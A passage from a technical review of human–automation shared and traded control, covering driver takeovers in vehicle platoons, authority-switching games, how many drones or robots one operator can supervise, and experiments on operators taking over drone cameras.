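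Disturbances shrank along the platoon when the automation had full control and when drivers had 20% of the authority. They grew when drivers had 40% or more, with the boundary at 32.7%. In a separate test, the vehicle in front of the platoon braked hard. The gaps stayed above the safety limit when the drivers' share was below 40%, but cars collided when drivers had most of the authority.

A driver who is leaving the platoon must eventually have full authority, but Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the driver's share below 30% until the gap is wide enough. When they raised the share gradually, the car avoided the hard braking that occurs at the start of a direct takeover.

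The existence of a threshold is more trustworthy than its exact value. The simulated drivers all followed the same model, with no individual differences, and all shared control at the same time. If a single driver takes over in an otherwise automated platoon, that car may amplify a disturbance once, but the cars behind it can then damp the disturbance.

### Adjusting the driver's share during the takeover

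A gradual takeover needs a rule for raising the driver's share of control. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) compares six such rules in a game where the driver and the automation both apply torque to the steering wheel. Each tries to minimise a cost function that combines path-following errors with steering effort. They settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could lower its own cost by changing its steering alone. The software changes how much weight each side gives to path errors instead of blending their torques, so a party with little authority hardly tries to correct those errors.

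Shehmar and colleagues measured how ten people steered in a simulator and fitted a driver model to each. The simulated drivers changed lanes at 120 km/h while control passed to them between the third and eighth seconds. Giving them full authority at once produced the largest errors. Sharing authority equally until the eighth second reduced the error score by about 11% in a double lane change. An adaptive rule did even better. It gives the driver at most half the authority during the transition, and less whenever the car strays from the planned path.

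The score counts the driver's steering effort as well as the car's errors, which favours rules that leave more of the steering to the automation. Under the adaptive rule, the driver's share jumps from half or less to full authority at the eighth second, even if the driver is still struggling. The rule also assumes that the planned path is right, so a driver who swerves around an obstacle that the automation has missed would lose authority for leaving the path.

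For their robot arm, Guler and colleagues chose the opposite rule, under which the automation's share of control falls as its disagreement with the operator grows. Their rule suits an operator who intervenes because the machine is wrong, while the adaptive rule suits a driver who is still regaining control of the car. The size of the disagreement alone does not distinguish these situations.

The driver may also behave differently from one moment to the next. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) models a driver who switches at random between two ways of driving. The driver mostly seeks a preferred speed when the task is easy and reacts more to the speed of the car ahead when it is hard. Using recorded traffic from a Californian motorway, the paper estimates that an easy spell lasts 22 seconds on average and a hard one 9. The automation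 can't observe the driver's state directly, so its design allows for wrong guesses.

In a simulation, a car merged between two others after the front car had braked and sped up again. With the driver alone, the speed disturbance of the rear car was on average 1.59 times that of the front car. When automation added its own acceleration to the driver's, the ratio fell to 0.86, so the disturbance shrank from front to rear. But the automation supplied about three-quarters of the control effort and sometimes strongly opposed the driver's input. Drivers have little real authority when the software often cancels their commands, even if it always includes them.

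Wu and colleagues therefore designed a second controller that penalized the automation's effort. With a moderate penalty, the ratio stayed between about 0.82 and 0.88, and the lane change took roughly 6 seconds instead of 4.6. With a heavy penalty, the automation's share of the effort fell below 43%, but the disturbance shrank less. In a replay of one recorded lane change, the ratio was 2.28 for the driver alone and 2.02 with the second controller, so the disturbance still doubled.

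### Share or trade?

These calculations show that both arrangements can fail, but not which is better for people. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) sets out a debate that the three researchers had held in front of students for ten years. Abbink argued for haptic shared control and de Winter for traded control.

Abbink bases his case for shared control on responsibility. If drivers must correct the automation whenever it fails, they need to know what it is doing, and people are bad at watching a machine that usually works. A driver who feels the automation through the wheel notices its limits early and is already steering when it fails. He cites a simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing control stayed on the road, while those who had handed it over did not. He accepts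 that trading control is better once the automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility.

De Winter replied that such failures are rare and that the experiment placed one at the worst possible moment. He argued that keeping drivers in the loop also lets their mistakes affect the steering. He took collision rates from a simulator study of emergency steering and assumed that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, he expected 10 collisions with the automation in full control, 55 when drivers shared control with strong guidance, and 228 with weak guidance.

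Abbink would exclude emergency systems from the comparison because they act only briefly, faster than a person can, and don't cause people to stop paying attention. De Winter objected that this excludes the counterexample by definition. But Abbink has a point, since the automation in that study disconnected the steering wheel and the driver could not override it. The numbers support letting a machine overrule a person in a brief emergency, but they provide much less evidence about a person who has to supervise a machine for an hour and then take over.

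De Winter is more convincing about everyday driving. In one study he cites, haptic guidance reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, while drivers went about 8 km/h faster. Drivers also have to steer against the automation when they disagree with it. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a simulator study with 24 drivers, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) found that the more drivers and the automation struggled over the steering, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them.

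Petermeijer, the third author, thought that the other two had chosen evidence to suit their cases. Much like Abbink and colleagues in 2018, he proposed trading control where the automation can give early warning, as on a motorway, and sharing it where failure may come suddenly, as in a city. He also noted that little evidence supported Abbink's claim that holding the wheel keeps a driver attentive. His proposal is a hypothesis too, since direct comparisons of traded and shared control were still rare.

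By this reasoning, trading control suits the search drone's camera. A late takeover loses only some video, and the operator usually wants to look somewhere other than where the search pattern is pointing the camera. The choice is harder for a remotely driven car in a city. The car may need help without warning, which favours sharing control, but a slow network makes it dangerous to send the steering forces back to the driver's hands. The car can still blend the driver's commands with its own, but the driver then loses the feedback through touch that Abbink's argument depends on.

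## Decision models: when to take over, and across how many vehicles

Designers can use stability analysis to determine whether a person and a machine can exchange control safely, but it doesn't show whether a particular takeover is worth the effort or which vehicle the operator should help first when several need attention. Researchers study these choices by assigning a penalty to each option and finding the option with the lowest penalty.

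### Wait, override or agree

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a takeover as a game between an operator and a machine that share a goal. At each time step, one of them has control and either can request a switch. If the operator has control, the machine takes over only when both request it. If the machine has control, a joint request always succeeds, but a request from the operator alone succeeds only with probability p. In *Flip-Team*, another account of the same game, an override can fail because the interface is slow or because the software that settles conflicting commands gives the machine priority.

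Suppose a takeover costs the operator h, mainly in mental effort, and an agreed handoff also costs the machine a. Let D be the reduction in expected future cost if the operator has control from the next step. An operator who overrides alone incurs h regardless of the outcome and gains D with probability p, so the expected cost changes by h − pD compared with waiting. In an agreed handoff, both sides incur their costs and the transfer is certain, so the expected cost changes by h + a − D.

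Overriding alone is therefore better than waiting if the operator's advantage, D, is greater than h/p, and better than an agreed handoff if D is less than a/(1 − p). With h = 2, a = 3 and p = 0.7, overriding alone is the best choice when D is between about 2.9 and 10.

| Operator's advantage D | Cost of overriding alone, compared with waiting | Cost of an agreed handoff, compared with waiting | Cheapest choice |
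|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.6 | +3 | Wait |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0 | Override alone |
| 12 | −6.4 | −7 | Agreed handoff |

When the advantage is very large, the 30% risk of a failed override costs more than the machine's part in the handoff.

As the override becomes less reliable, the lower limit rises and the upper limit falls. They meet when p = h/(h + a), which is 0.4 here. Below that value of p, overriding alone is never the best choice, and the operator should wait unless an agreed handoff prevents more loss than it adds. This requires D to exceed h + a, or 5.

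The published rule is slightly wrong in this range. It starts agreed handoffs at an advantage of a/(1 − p), which is 3.75 when p is 0.2. At an advantage of 4, the two sides would therefore give up 5 to gain 4. The correct limit is h + a whenever p is below the threshold.

The handback also carries a penalty of h + a, so it is worthwhile only when the machine's advantage exceeds 5. An operator who took over at an advantage of 3 would therefore keep control even after the machine became slightly better. This gap discourages rapid switching, much as a dwell time does, but it comes from the penalty on each switch and does not guarantee stability.

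The advantage D depends on how much of the mission remains. Banik and Hovakimyan calculate D backwards from the last step, where only the final cost matters, to the present. A takeover near the end leaves the operator little time to improve the outcome. If the search drone has ten seconds of flight left, even an operator who points the camera much better may not gain enough to justify interrupting other work.

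### What p measures

In *Flip-Team*, p is the chance that an attempted override works. Banik and Hovakimyan also use it for the operator's tendency to intervene, which falls when the operator is tired or trusts the machine too much. The equations are the same for both meanings, but the remedies differ. A better radio link may make an override more likely to work, while an alert may make the operator more likely to attempt one.

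The second meaning also fits the equations less well. An operator who never reaches for the controls incurs no takeover cost, so h should apply only when the operator acts. The expected saving is then p(D − h), and an override is better than waiting whenever D exceeds h, however small p is. In the example, the lower limit falls from 2.9 to 2.

Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating the propensity from the operator's record. The software calculates how often the operator intervened when the machine had control and had not asked for a handoff. A running version of the estimate gives more weight to recent behaviour. If the estimate is 0.5 and each new observation has a weight of 0.1, one intervention raises it to 0.55. When the estimate falls below the threshold, the software should stop relying on the operator and consider an alert.

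A low count of interventions could also mean that the automation has been doing well. An attentive operator who has had no reason to touch the camera for an hour produces the same record as one who has fallen asleep. The estimate would be more useful if it counted only moments when the automation was clearly making a mistake.

The game also assumes that both sides have the same goal. On the hillside, the operator may want to stay on the orange patch, while the search pattern is designed to cover ground. *Flip Co-op*, the 2025 version of the game, allows for partly different goals by looking for a single function that falls whenever either side makes a change that benefits that side. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but someone still has to decide how much unsearched ground a closer look at the patch is worth.

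### Simulations without people

The tests of these rules involved no human subjects. Banik and Hovakimyan used one computer controller for the machine and another for the operator. The operator's controller corrected errors more strongly, at a higher cost.

In the simplest simulation, the threshold for overriding alone was p = 0.64, but overrides first became worthwhile at about p = 0.68 because the useful range of D just above the threshold was too narrow to contain any of the values that arose. At p = 0.9, an override was the best choice in 32 of the 40 time steps.

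A second simulation had a car keep to the centre of its lane at 15 metres per second. An upper bound on the cost was 270 with the machine always in control, 223 with the operator always in control and 220 under the game's rule. The bound under the rule was therefore 19% lower than the machine's but only about 1% lower than the operator's. The simulation set p at 0.6, and the threshold for these costs is 0.67, so overriding alone could never be the best choice, and the result is little evidence of the value of an override button.

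The third simulation, of a drone descending to a target altitude, compared four ways of assigning control over 1,000 random starts.

| Who had control | Average total cost | Share of time under the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Always the machine | 45.6 | 0% |
| Always the operator | 43.2 | 100% |
| The operator whenever the error was above a fixed limit | 55.3 | 41% |
| Whoever the game's rule selected | 40.5 | 56% |

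The game's rule had a cost 11% lower than leaving the machine in control and 6% lower than leaving the operator in control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 47% and 35%, which contradict its table. The reported policy also has the operator overriding early in the descent, when p was 0.3, below the threshold of 0.6. These results are less trustworthy than the comparison of costs behind the rule.

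In Banik and Hovakimyan's tests, switching control whenever the error crossed a limit did worse than never switching. This is a useful warning because the rule seems natural. However, they tried only one limit, and they returned control to the machine at the same error that had triggered the takeover. A designer would normally leave a margin between the takeover and return thresholds.

These simulations also make the penalty for taking over proportional to the square of the vehicle's error. This makes the calculation fast, but it means there is no penalty for taking over a vehicle that is exactly on course, even though a real operator would still have to work out what the vehicle is doing.

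### One operator, several vehicles

An operator who takes over one of several vehicles also leaves the others unattended. Neglect time and interaction time determine how many vehicles one person can look after. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring its performance back up. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy.

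If each vehicle can go 10 minutes without attention and then needs 1 minute, the operator can serve ten others before the first needs help again. The upper limit, known as fan-out, is

N = NT/IT + 1,

where NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. In this case N is 11.

For a mixed fleet, it is easier to add up the share of the operator's attention that each vehicle needs, which is IT/(NT + IT). Each vehicle in the example takes one-eleventh. Suppose one drone's camera often needs help, so that its neglect time is 4 minutes and its interaction time is 2. That drone takes a third of the operator's attention and leaves enough for seven of the others, so the fleet shrinks from eleven to eight. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues applied the same idea in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005) to work out which combinations of robots one person can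 manage.

Such limits apply when vehicles need help one at a time. In practice, two may need help at once, and one has to wait. A standard queueing model shows the effect of this waiting. It keeps the averages of 10 minutes and 1 minute but lets both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions.

| Vehicles | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
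| 4 | 35% | 19 s |
| 8 | 66% | 65 s |
| 11 | 84% | 129 s |

With eleven vehicles, the operator has nothing to do for about a sixth of the time, yet the average vehicle waits more than two minutes for attention. A search drone flying at 12 metres per second would travel about 1.5 kilometres during that wait, compared with about 230 metres during the average wait with four vehicles. A manager who looks only at how busy the operator is would see spare capacity, even though the operator is already losing track of what the drones find.

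Vehicles also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that they need help. Lecture slides from MIT call this delay a wait for situational awareness, and separate it from time in the queue and the time the operator needs to understand and solve the problem. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that the wait for awareness reduced an operator's capacity by 36%, compared with a model that left out waiting. This happened even in a highly automated system that acted unless the operator objected, which should have kept the other waits short. A reduction of that size would lower the limit of 11 vehicles to 7.

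The time an operator spends noticing and thinking is hard to measure directly, because someone studying a screen may not touch any controls. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measured how many robots a person could run and how long each robot stayed active, then calculated the interaction effort from those figures. If each robot stays active for 11 minutes and a person can keep only five going, each one takes about 2.2 minutes of attention, even if the operator uses the joystick for only one minute.

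*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) questions whether neglect time is the right starting point and introduces a model that predicts capacity more accurately than the usual ones based on it. The simple formula is still useful as an upper limit, because it leaves out delays that can only reduce capacity, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many remote staff a robotaxi company needs.

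The number of vehicles also depends on the operator's task. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, studied experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. One operator could supervise up to 15 drones with moderate automation but manage the missions and cameras of only three.

Operators in the supervision study checked that each drone was working properly. At first they compared 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist, which took about five minutes. Better displays and automatic fault warnings let them supervise more drones, but wouldn't help someone searching video for a hiker. The study had only five participants, all men with at least four years' experience, so 15 drones is closer to what experts can achieve than to a safe number for beginners.

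Porat and colleagues compared a single operator at maximum capacity with a team handling the same number of vehicles. Teams generally did better, but a single operator had an advantage when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because team members then had to spend time coordinating. Three drones searching adjoining strips of one hillside come close to this exception, though a second person could still take over one camera while the first watched the other two.

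### How often to ask for a new plan

Automation can also use up the operator's attention by requiring decisions too often. A computer can divide tasks among vehicles faster than a person can and produce a new plan whenever anything changes. According to Porat and colleagues, Cummings and colleagues compared three replanning rates in a 2010 study of operators supervising a network of different types of unmanned vehicles. Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and made the whole system perform worse.

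If an operator needs 15 seconds to judge a proposed plan, a prompt every 30 seconds takes half of their time, and a prompt every two minutes takes an eighth. The fleet may also lose more from the interruptions than it gains from slightly better plans. But long intervals between prompts leave vehicles following outdated plans, so the best rate depends on how quickly the situation changes and how long a person needs to understand it.

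A planner can replan in response to events instead of at fixed intervals. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents such a planner for large robot fleets. The planner makes a new plan when the robots have finished more than half of their assigned tasks, the operator changes the mission, or a team reports that it cannot carry out its plan. Replanning does not interrupt tasks already under way. The operator can add or cancel a mission, change its deadline or priority, or assign particular robots to it.

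In a simulation, a fleet of 80 robots completed 32 tasks in about three minutes and replanned 12 times. At one point the operator raised the priority of one task while giving another task ten of the robots the first one needed. The software displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose which request to follow.

The researchers also varied how many tasks had to finish before the system replanned. Raising the number from two to six cut total planning time from 9.3 to 3.5 seconds but increased average response time by about 40%. Their comparisons with other planners covered response time, planning time and success rate, but not the operator's workload. They show that software can coordinate 80 robots from a few high-level requests, but not that a person can supervise that many well.

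### Short takeovers or long ones

An operator who takes over has to decide how long to stay in control. A brief correction frees the operator sooner, but the vehicle may soon need another. In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for software that steers a delivery robot along pavements.

The researchers used 29 recorded scenarios and deliberately gave the robot unreliable target points. An automatic judge checked each path the software proposed and called for a takeover if the path overlapped too much with an obstacle or departed from the route a human operator had driven. They then assumed different lengths for each takeover.

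| Length of each takeover | Takeovers per minute | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 17.9 | 6.0% |
| 1 s | 9.1 | 14.9% |
| 2 s | 7.0 | 22.4% |
| 3 s | 5.9 | 28.0% |

When each takeover lasts longer, there are fewer of them, because the person is already in control when some of the later errors would have occurred. Total time under human control still rises, because the person also drives stretches the software could have managed.

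Whether short or long takeovers are better depends on how long the operator needs to refocus before each one, which the table does not include. With the shortest takeovers, the operator is in control for 3.6 seconds of each minute and has to refocus about 18 times. With the longest, the operator is in control for 16.8 seconds and has to refocus about 6 times. The two take the same total time if refocusing takes 1.1 seconds. If it takes two seconds, the short takeovers use about 39 seconds of each minute and the long ones about 29. An operator watching several vehicles probably needs more than a second to switch between them, so a rule that minimises time on the joystick could easily increase the total work.

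Ma and colleagues also let the person guide the robot without steering it, by typing an instruction, sketching a path on the video or drawing an arrow for speed and direction. With two-second interventions, typed instructions reduced the share of time under human control from 22.4% to 12.5%. The paper's claim that takeovers became 44% less frequent is based on this drop, because it counts video frames under human control. The number of separate takeovers rose from 7.0 to 10.2 per minute. Typed instructions therefore reduce steering effort but may not let one person look after more robots.

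These figures are more useful for describing the trade-off than for predicting real workloads. The judge was software, and because the video was recorded, a correction could not change what the robot encountered next. The researchers also chose busy scenarios. In a small trial on real pavements, covering 16 routes and about 2.8 kilometres, humans controlled the robot only 1.73% of the time. That trial compared navigation systems and did not test different takeover lengths.

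### When leaving a group alone helps

Neglect time is based on the assumption that a vehicle does worse the longer an operator ignores it. But a robot swarm, a group whose members steer by reacting to their neighbours, can do better when the operator waits between commands. The swarm needs time to settle after each command, and a new one sent too early can delay it or break it into groups that have lost contact with each other. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence".

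Suppose a swarm has split into two halves that are 180 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second. The robots can relay messages up to 100 metres. If the operator sends a new destination now through the nearer half, that half drives away and the other never receives the command. If the operator waits eight seconds before sending it, the halves are within range of each other and the whole swarm receives the command.

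Waiting can help even when every robot hears the command at once. In a simple model, the centre of the swarm moves towards its target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance:

x′ = 0.1(g − x),

where x is its position in metres and g is the target. The swarm starts at 0 with a target of 200 metres, and the operator then decides that it should stop at 100.

| When the operator sends the new target | When the swarm settles within 1 metre of it |
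|---|---|
| At once | 46 s |
| After 7 s | 7 s |
| After 20 s | 63 s |
| After 53 s, when the swarm has settled at 200 metres | 99 s |

The swarm moves faster when its target is further away, so it reaches 100 metres sooner under the old command than it would under the new one. Sending the new target as the swarm passes that point saves 39 seconds. Waiting for the swarm to settle completely is the worst of the four choices, so it is not a safe general rule.

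To find the best moment to send a new command, an operator needs to know where the swarm is, how it is moving and how it will respond. Software with an accurate model could calculate that moment and show a countdown, but a delayed or incomplete picture of the swarm would make the countdown wrong. The calculation also leaves out the consequences of letting the swarm continue towards the old target. If there is a cliff on the way, the operator should send the new command immediately.

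The three search drones fly separate strips and do not steer by each other, so ignoring one of them brings no such benefit. That would change if they automatically redivided the hillside whenever one fell behind. An operator who took over a drone during one redivision could trigger another before the first finished, and all three might spend their time flying between strips instead of searching them.

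## Experiments with operators who take over a camera

An operator who takes over only a drone's camera leaves the aircraft on its planned route, but that route was planned to suit the camera. *Gimbal control of an airborne Pan-Tilt-Zoom camera for visual search* (Chacón Ríos, Mondal and Tsourdos, 2025) describes a planner that uses the camera's field of view to cover as much ground as possible with little flying time, few turns and little overlap between images. Its routes covered the whole search area in simulation, but they would not if an operator pointed the camera elsewhere during the flight.

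### What the search loses

The area that goes unsearched during a takeover is

A = wvt,

where w is the width of the camera's view, v is the aircraft's speed over the ground and t is how long the operator points the camera elsewhere. At 20 metres per second with a view 100 metres wide, 30 seconds of manual pointing leaves 100 × 20 × 30 = 60,000 square metres unsearched. That is 6 hectares, in a strip 600 metres long.

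Neighbouring flight lines may cover part of the gap. If each strip overlaps the next by 20 metres on both sides, the neighbours cover 40 of the 100 metres, and the gap shrinks to 3.6 hectares. Minimising overlap saves flying time but reduces this coverage. The handback adds another 0.3 hectares to the gap, because a gimbal that turns at 60 degrees per second takes 1.5 seconds to swing back through 90 degrees.

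Holding the camera on one spot becomes less useful as the aircraft flies away. Suppose the orange patch is directly below a drone flying 100 metres up. After 30 seconds, the drone is about 608 metres from the patch. The patch looks a sixth of its original size unless the operator zooms in, and the camera points along the hillside at a shallow angle, so bushes or rocks may hide the patch.

The gimbal may also reach its limit. *Target Acquisition, Localization, and Surveillance using a Fixed-Wing Mini-UAV and Gimbaled Camera*, by Quigley, Goodrich and colleagues, describes gimbals for hand-launched drones, built from small motors that could turn the camera through only about 135 degrees. The team set this range to run from straight ahead round to the right. If the patch lies 40 metres to the right of the flight line, the camera reaches its limit when the aircraft is 40 metres past the patch,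 or two seconds after passing it at 20 metres per second. A patch on the left is out of reach from the start. Somebody has to turn the aircraft to keep either patch in view.

A geared version of the gimbal could turn the camera through a full circle, but its controller could select only 256 positions, about 1.4 degrees apart. At 600 metres, each step moves the centre of the picture by about 15 metres. Quigley's group preferred the simpler gimbal because it survived hard landings.

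If the automation was following something with the camera, the takeover also interrupts the tracking. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, so it could then be anywhere along a kilometre of road without junctions, or within a circle of 79 hectares on open ground. The tracking software can save the car's last position and direction to narrow the search, but these become less useful every second.

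Some drones also use their video to work out where they are, particularly when satellite positioning fails. If the operator points the camera at the horizon or zooms in on a tree, the autopilot has to estimate the drone's position from its last known speed. An error of half a metre per second in that speed puts the estimate 15 metres off after 30 seconds. A designer can fit a second, fixed camera for navigation, or block takeovers while the autopilot depends on the picture. The second camera adds weight, but blocking takeovers would stop the operator from looking at the orange patch.

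### Hold, continue, replan or follow

The aircraft can respond to a camera takeover in several ways. The table shows each one for the drone that loses its camera for 30 seconds.

| Response | Effect on the search | Effect on the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | No gap, but the rest of the search runs late | A multirotor hovers for 30 seconds; a fixed-wing drone circles and rejoins its line |
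| Continue and log the gap | 6 hectares stay unsearched until an aircraft returns | None at first; later, 600 metres of flying plus the trip there |
| Replan at once and turn back | The aircraft fills the gap before going on | 100 seconds of extra flying, if each of two turns takes 20 seconds |
| Let the aircraft follow the camera | The search stops for as long as the operator leads the aircraft | The aircraft leaves its line and may enter another drone's strip |

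Turning back takes so long because the drone flies the 600 metres twice more, once to film the gap and once to return to where it left off. A planner that waits may be able to fill the gap with less extra flying, for example when the drone passes it on its way home.

The aircraft can continue its flight while the operator takes a short look with the camera, provided that the software records where the camera pointed as well as where the aircraft flew. Operators are unlikely to fill gaps in the log from memory. *Towards Combining UAV and Sensor Operator Roles in UAV-Enabled Visual Search* (Cooper and Goodrich, 2008) describes an informal study in which eight people marked targets in simulated video from an automatic flight, then tried to draw the flight path. The path had only five straight segments, but the drawings looked almost random. When participants could take notes on paper, they remembered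 the shape better, but still did not know how long the segments were or where the drone had been.

In another informal study, five people watched video beside two maps, one showing the flight path and one for marking targets. Each flight passed 10 visible targets, but participants marked an average of 16.35 because they often failed to recognise targets they had already marked. Both studies were small and the participants were not steering, but the failures were large enough that a designer should not rely on an operator to remember gaps in coverage. Cooper and Goodrich suggest showing the operator a map of how well the drone has covered the area.

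They also ran a formal experiment in which 21 people directed a simulated drone by moving its destination on a map. The participants looked for 10 coloured spheres among 300 pyramids. They found fewer spheres when the video was on a separate screen than when it appeared on the map itself. Some coped with the separate screen by pressing a key that froze a frame of video and placed it on the map. They seemed to do better than the others who used that screen, although the researchers did not report a statistical test.

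A still frame could replace some takeovers. The operator on the hillside could study a still of the orange patch while the camera continued its search pattern, and take over only if the image was too blurred to show what the patch was.

### Letting the aircraft follow the camera

Quigley's group went furthest in linking the aircraft to the camera. In their system, the operator moves a target point on the ground, and the software flies the aircraft around that point and aims the camera at it.

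The operator first has to tell the software where the point is:

1. The operator flies towards the object, levels off and aims the camera. When the object crosses the centre of the picture, the operator presses a button, and the ground station saves the line of sight.
2. The operator does this again from another position, usually two or three times in all. The software calculates where the lines come closest to meeting.
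3. The aircraft begins to circle the calculated point. The operator corrects errors with a directional pad. Pressing right moves the point to the right in the picture, whichever way the aircraft is heading.

Let x and y be the aircraft's position relative to the target point, and r the radius of the circle it should fly. The autopilot steers in the direction given by

x′ = y + x(r² − x² − y²)/(αr²)
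y′ = −x + y(r² − x² − y²)/(αr²),

where α sets how gently the aircraft corrects its distance. On the circle, x² + y² equals r², so the terms in brackets vanish and the aircraft flies clockwise around the point. Outside the circle the brackets are negative and turn the aircraft inwards, and inside it they turn the aircraft outwards. Flying clockwise keeps the point off the right wing, within the gimbal's range. When the operator moves the point, x and y change, and the aircraft curves towards the new circle without any further command.

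In flight tests, an operator moved the point along a rural street and the aircraft followed in a chain of loops. The loops were distorted but usable in winds of 65% of the aircraft's maximum airspeed. Above 75%, the aircraft strayed far off course and someone had to fly it by hand. The group also gave operators one joystick for the aircraft and another for the camera. Even experienced operators found it "virtually impossible" to use both at once, because the signals lagged and the operators lost their sense of direction. They could use the joysticks alternately. These demonstrations had no comparison group, so they show that the method is workable but not how much it improves a search.

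The method has a clear advantage over flying on when there is a suspected find. A drone circling at a height of 100 metres and a radius of 100 metres stays about 141 metres from the patch and completes a lap every 31 seconds. But the circle is 200 metres across, twice the width of the search strip, so the software has to check for other aircraft before it acts on the camera control.

### Sharing the pointing with automation

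How long an operator needs the camera depends partly on how hard it is to point. Following a moving object is difficult because the aircraft is moving too. Korteling and van der Borg (1994), in *Partial camera automation in a simulated Unmanned Air Vehicle*, tested whether automation could take over that part of the job. In their experiment at TNO, a Dutch research institute, 16 participants used a joystick to keep a simulated truck in the centre of the picture. The truck drove at 60 km/h, and the simulated drone filming it flew at 120 km/h from 4 to 6 kilometres away.

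In half of the trials, software turned the camera to compensate for the drone's forward motion. Motors moved the joystick to match, so the operator could feel each correction. The operator added movements to follow the truck. This is shared control, but the two commands add up instead of averaging:

u = u_h + u_a.

When the operator adds nothing, the camera keeps looking at the same spot on the ground.

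The researchers also varied how often the video updated, using either two or five frames a second. Military systems at the time typically ran at one to four. For eight participants, the joystick set how fast the camera turned, as was usual. For the other eight, it set the camera's angle, which was harder because the correct direction to push changed as the camera turned. The table gives the average tracking error in arc minutes, or sixtieths of a degree. At 5 kilometres, one arc minute is about 1.5 metres.

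| What the joystick set | Pictures per second | Error without compensation | Error with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning speed | 5 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Turning speed | 2 | 10.8 | 8.2 |
| Angle | 5 | 40.0 | 15.5 |
| Angle | 2 | 79.9 | 37.7 |

Compensation helped in every case, but with the usual joystick it reduced the error by only 1.7 arc minutes, while the faster video reduced it by 4.9. Korteling and van der Borg conclude that the two helped equally, since each reduced the average error by about 18 arc minutes, but most of that reduction came from the awkward joystick. Compensation reduced reported mental effort only among participants using the awkward joystick. An engineer with ordinary controls and a poor video link should therefore improve the link first.

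Compensation may help more on a search drone, which flies much closer to what it films. When a drone flies at 20 metres per second and a height of 100 metres, the direction to a spot directly below it changes by about 11 degrees per second. In the TNO simulation, the drone's forward motion changed the direction to the truck by at most about half a degree per second. Without compensation, the search drone's operator would have to swing the camera more than twenty times as fast to keep a motionless hiker in view.

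The joystick's own movements needed careful tuning because, in early trials, movements that were too strong interfered with the operators' attempts to follow the truck. Korteling and van der Borg also doubted that operators always need to feel such help. Gyroscopes already steadied the camera when the drone turned, and operators didn't need to feel that correction in the joystick.

### Flying and searching at once

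The participants at TNO had no other task. *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) studied what happens when one person has to fly the drone, search the video and watch for faults. Eighteen student pilots each flew three simulated missions of 50 to 70 minutes. A mission had ten legs, with an easily visible building to inspect at the end of each and a camouflaged bunker somewhere along the way. Four gauges showed the state of the aircraft's systems, and a needle occasionally drifted into the red.

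When participants spotted a bunker or building, they pressed a button that made the drone circle. They could point the camera sideways and zoom in only once the drone was in this holding pattern, so taking full control of the camera left no gap in the search.

On one mission the participants steered by hand and read everything from the screen. On another they still steered by hand, but heard spoken instructions and an alarm when a gauge went into the red. On the third they typed in each destination and the automation flew there in a straight line.

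With the automation flying, participants found 90% of the bunkers, compared with about 47% when they steered by hand without sound. Part of the difference came from straighter flying, because all the bunkers lay on the direct line between buildings. When participants steered by hand, 28% of the bunkers never appeared in the picture, and participants found about 66% of the rest. If every bunker had appeared, they might have found 66% by hand, and the remaining gap of 24 percentage points is probably due to the attention that the automation freed. In a real search, missing people would not all lie under the planned line, so the benefit of straighter flying would be smaller or harder to predict.

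The alarm helped participants notice gauge problems during ordinary flight, but it made no measurable difference while they were inspecting something with the camera. During inspections, they took 7 to 10 seconds longer to deal with a gauge than in quiet flight. Handling a bunker and a gauge together took at least as long as handling them one after the other. Wickens and Dixon attribute this to the mental work of zooming, keeping the object in view and working out compass directions, which left no attention even for a sound. They did not record eye movements, so participants may instead have heard the alarm and decided to finish the inspection first.

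Under either explanation, an alarm may get no response while the operator inspects a bunker, which took about 15 seconds. The automation has to keep the aircraft safe for at least that long without help. The audible alarm did help participants find bunkers that appeared just after a gauge went wrong. Without the alarm, they found only 17% of these bunkers, compared with 50% at other times. With it, they dealt with the gauge sooner and had time to look back at the video.

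Hand steering also got worse over time. In the missions without navigation automation, participants strayed over 50% farther from the planned line in the second half than in the first. They may have been tired or given more attention to the search. Their rate of finding bunkers did not change significantly, so any extra attention did not noticeably help.

### Searching several videos

An operator who takes over one camera may still have to watch the others. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) reports Air Force experiments in which participants watched one, two or four videos at a time and clicked on targets. Participants never steered a camera, so the results apply only to watching.

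In a test with one-minute clips, 24 participants found about 75% of the targets, however many videos they watched. But false alarms rose from 1.4 with one video to 2.2 with two and 4.8 with four. The researchers suspected that the clips were too short and contained too few targets to strain anyone, so they made a harder test.

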